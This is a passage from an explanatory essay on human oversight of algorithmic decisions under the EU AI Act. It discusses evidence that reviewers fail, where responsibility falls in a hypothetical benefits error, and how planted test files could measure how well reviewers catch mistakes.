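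The same regulation softened a general duty to train staff. Organisations must now support their staff's "AI literacy" but need not guarantee any particular level of it. Article 26 sets a higher standard for people assigned to oversight, who must have the necessary competence.

### The evidence that overseers fail

Green makes two arguments against oversight policies. The first is that people mostly cannot do what the policies call for. Of the 41 policies he collected, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven require involvement to be "meaningful". None of those seven defines the term precisely, but together they suggest that reviewers must be free to disagree with the system, understand it and consider all relevant information.

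Green finds little evidence that any of these would solve the problem. Judges can already override risk scores, and often do so to detain people whose scores favour release. Explaining a prediction can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Reviewers told to consider everything still give extra weight to what the software highlights, so a risk score can lead a judge to think more about risk and less about other aims of sentencing. London police officers who checked facial recognition matches judged three times as many to be correct as actually were.

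He also sees a mismatch between the task and the people given it. An agency usually buys software because it expects better predictions than its staff make, but then asks the same staff to catch the software's mistakes, even though judging whether a prediction is sound can be harder than making one.

This argument is weaker where reviewers have information that the software lacks. Green acknowledges that child-protection staff in Allegheny County, who could read the family records, overrode many faulty scores. The evidence is therefore a reason not to assume that oversight works, but it does not show that every form of oversight must fail.

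### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight in an experiment published in 2025. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some recommendations came from a system that discriminated and others from one programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

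The fair system made participants' choices less biased by gender, although their own prejudices still had some effect. In later interviews, they said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

These results do not necessarily mean that the professionals were careless. Almost every rejected applicant has some weakness, so a discriminatory refusal can look reasonable on its own. The pattern appears only when someone compares many applications, for example by checking how often the system recommends men and women with similar qualifications. An analyst with the records of 2,000 applicants can do that much more easily than a recruiter who opens one file at a time. The participants might also have been more careful if they had been choosing among real applicants.

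### False reassurance and misplaced blame

Green also argues that oversight policies make flawed systems acceptable. He thinks that if officials do not trust a system to decide without frequent human correction, they should improve it or stop using it. Adding a reviewer lets them use the system without improving it. Austria's employment service, for example, promoted the objectivity and precision of an algorithm for assessing job seekers, but described it as only a "second opinion" when critics pointed out its limits.

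Oversight policies also shift responsibility down to the people who use the system. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a plainly incorrect facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers who used it. The chief said the investigation had failed, not the technology, although he had also said the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green holds the chief and the companies mainly responsible because they put the technology into use.

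A tool that is usually wrong can still provide leads if officers investigate each one properly. But then the investigation is the only protection against a false arrest, and a chief who knows the error rate has to make sure officers carry it out.

M.C. Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone helps explain why operators so often get the blame. Designers, managers, operators and machines share control over a complex system, but courts and the public still tend to focus on the person at the controls. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a control-room light showed only that the system had sent a command to close it. The operators did not realise the valve was open, and they took much of the blame.

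Elish also discusses the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude had to take over within seconds. They made serious mistakes, but other people had designed the handover and decided how much practice pilots got. A benefits reviewer can be in a similar position if she approves correct recommendations for months and then has to recognise a wrong one.

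### Who is responsible for one wrong refusal

Suppose the AI Act's duties already apply to a benefits office that uses AI to look for undeclared income. A cleaner's employer changes its name in June. The software counts the old and new names as two jobs and recommends stopping her housing benefit. A reviewer confirms the recommendation after six minutes, and the cleaner falls behind with her rent.

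The developer had seen this fault in testing but left it out of the instructions. It is responsible for the faulty calculation and for not warning the office, which left reviewers unaware of what to check. If the developer had disclosed the fault and the office had not told its reviewers, the office would bear more of the responsibility.

The office never tested the software on its own old files. By the time it stopped the cleaner's benefit, 30 other people had complained about the same fault. The office should have reported the fault to the developer and the regulator and suspended the system, so it is responsible for letting the error reach her, whatever the developer did.

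The manager expected each reviewer to finish 70 files in a seven-hour day, which allows six minutes per file. Reviewers had to write an explanation only if they disagreed with the software. The manager is responsible for these conditions if he chose them. If the directors set the target and ignored his objections, most of that responsibility is theirs.

The reviewer could have opened the payslips and seen that the cleaner had one job, but she deserves little blame for missing it, because she had six minutes and no warning about the fault. But if the cleaner's letter about the name change was the first page in the file and the reviewer ignored it, she failed at a task she had the time and information to do.

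Articles 14 and 26 place their duties on the developer and the office, not on the manager or reviewer personally. This allocation fits the facts of this case, but the office can still discipline the reviewer and change nothing else.

Compensation is a separate problem. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, notes that the European Commission dropped a proposed directive on AI liability in February 2025 and has not replaced it. New EU rules on defective products, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, will make it easier to prove that software was defective. But they mainly cover injury and damage to property or data, so they probably won't help someone who lost a benefit. The cleaner would have to rely on her appeal, data protection law or national rules on the liability of public bodies.

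### Justifying the system before using it

Green proposes "institutional oversight" rather than banning all government algorithms or letting algorithms decide alone. Before using a system, an agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, and give evidence that the proposed human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The agency would then publish this justification, and could use the system only after public review and approval.

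The benefits office could produce such evidence by giving its reviewers 2,000 old files, half with the software's recommendation and half without, and comparing their decisions with those of an independent panel. If 1 percent of claimants had an employer that changed its name, the sample would include about 20 of their files, so the office might well have found the fault before it affected anyone.

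The AI Act adopts part of this idea. Article 27, as adopted in 2024, requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights and describe their oversight measures before first using the system. But a public body can describe its measures accurately without knowing whether they work, and the article does not require public approval before the system is used.

Green's proposal could also turn into a formality. The officials who write the justification may already have chosen the system, and few members of the public have the time or knowledge to question a technical report. By his own standard, the approval process needs evidence that it prevents bad systems. A demanding test for new systems may also protect a bad existing process. If caseworkers working alone wrongly refuse 15 percent of claims, delaying a system that would reduce this to 8 percent harms people too.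 The office should have to test its current method alongside the new one.

Removing reviewers would do harm even where their average accuracy is disappointing. Nobody would contact a claimant whose file lacks a decisive fact, or notice a new fault before people complained. Some reviewers can also improve. Green cites experiments in which people used an algorithm better if they first recorded their own preliminary decision. He thinks it is still unclear how far training and design can improve oversight, but doubts they can fix it completely.

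### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Airports test whether screeners are paying attention by using software to insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and record whether the screener notices. A benefits office could do the same by adding files whose recommendations are known to be wrong to a reviewer's queue. It would use invented claimants or old cases so that a missed error could not harm anyone. Reviewers would know that tests take place, but not which files are tests.

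The office would also have to plant correct recommendations, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error. Suppose reviewers correct 60 percent of the wrong refusals in the test and overturn 5 percent of the correct ones. What this means in practice depends on how often the software is wrong:

| Per 10,000 recommended refusals | Software wrong in 4% | Software wrong in 20% |
|---|---|---|
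| Wrong refusals before review | 400 | 2,000 |
| Wrong refusals that reviewers correct | 240 | 1,200 |
| Correct refusals that reviewers overturn | 480 | 400 |
| Total mistakes after review | 640 | 1,200 |

With the more accurate software, review cuts wrong refusals from 400 to 160 but raises total mistakes from 400 to 640. The office might still want the review if it considers a wrong refusal more than twice as bad as a wrong payment. It should make that choice openly, because the 60 percent catch rate alone would make the review look like a clear success.

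Planted errors measure only the kinds of mistake the office thought of, so they would not have revealed the fault with employers' names if nobody had known about it. Reviewers will also be more alert than usual if a tenth of the queue consists of errors. Small tests give only a rough estimate of an individual's performance. A reviewer who catches 18 of 30 planted errors has a measured rate of 60 percent, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. With 200 planted errors across the office, the margin falls to about seven points. The results are therefore more useful for judging the office's procedure than for punishing one reviewer.

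### What a regulator should ask to see

Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, points out that Article 14 requires overseers to be capable of effective oversight, but regulators mostly see procedures. An organisation can easily prove that it appointed an overseer and held a training course, but neither shows that the overseer can catch a mistake. In one study that Bauer cites, 40 clinicians used AI to help diagnose knee injuries. Although trained professionals looked at every scan, automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with the AI's help.

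A regulator could ask for the results of planted tests and an independent check of a random sample of real decisions. The check would measure the software's error rate, which planted tests cannot do. To test for discrimination, the organisation could plant pairs of files that differ only in the applicant's sex or nationality, then compare the software's recommendations and the final decisions.

The regulator should also check whether reviewers have real authority. It can use records to check how often managers reversed an override, whether staff who disagreed with the software missed their targets, and what happened after someone reported a fault. In the benefits office, the regulator would look for the date of the first complaint about a changed employer's name and the date the office suspended the system. If the office cannot produce the second date, the regulator should give very little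 weight to its training certificates.
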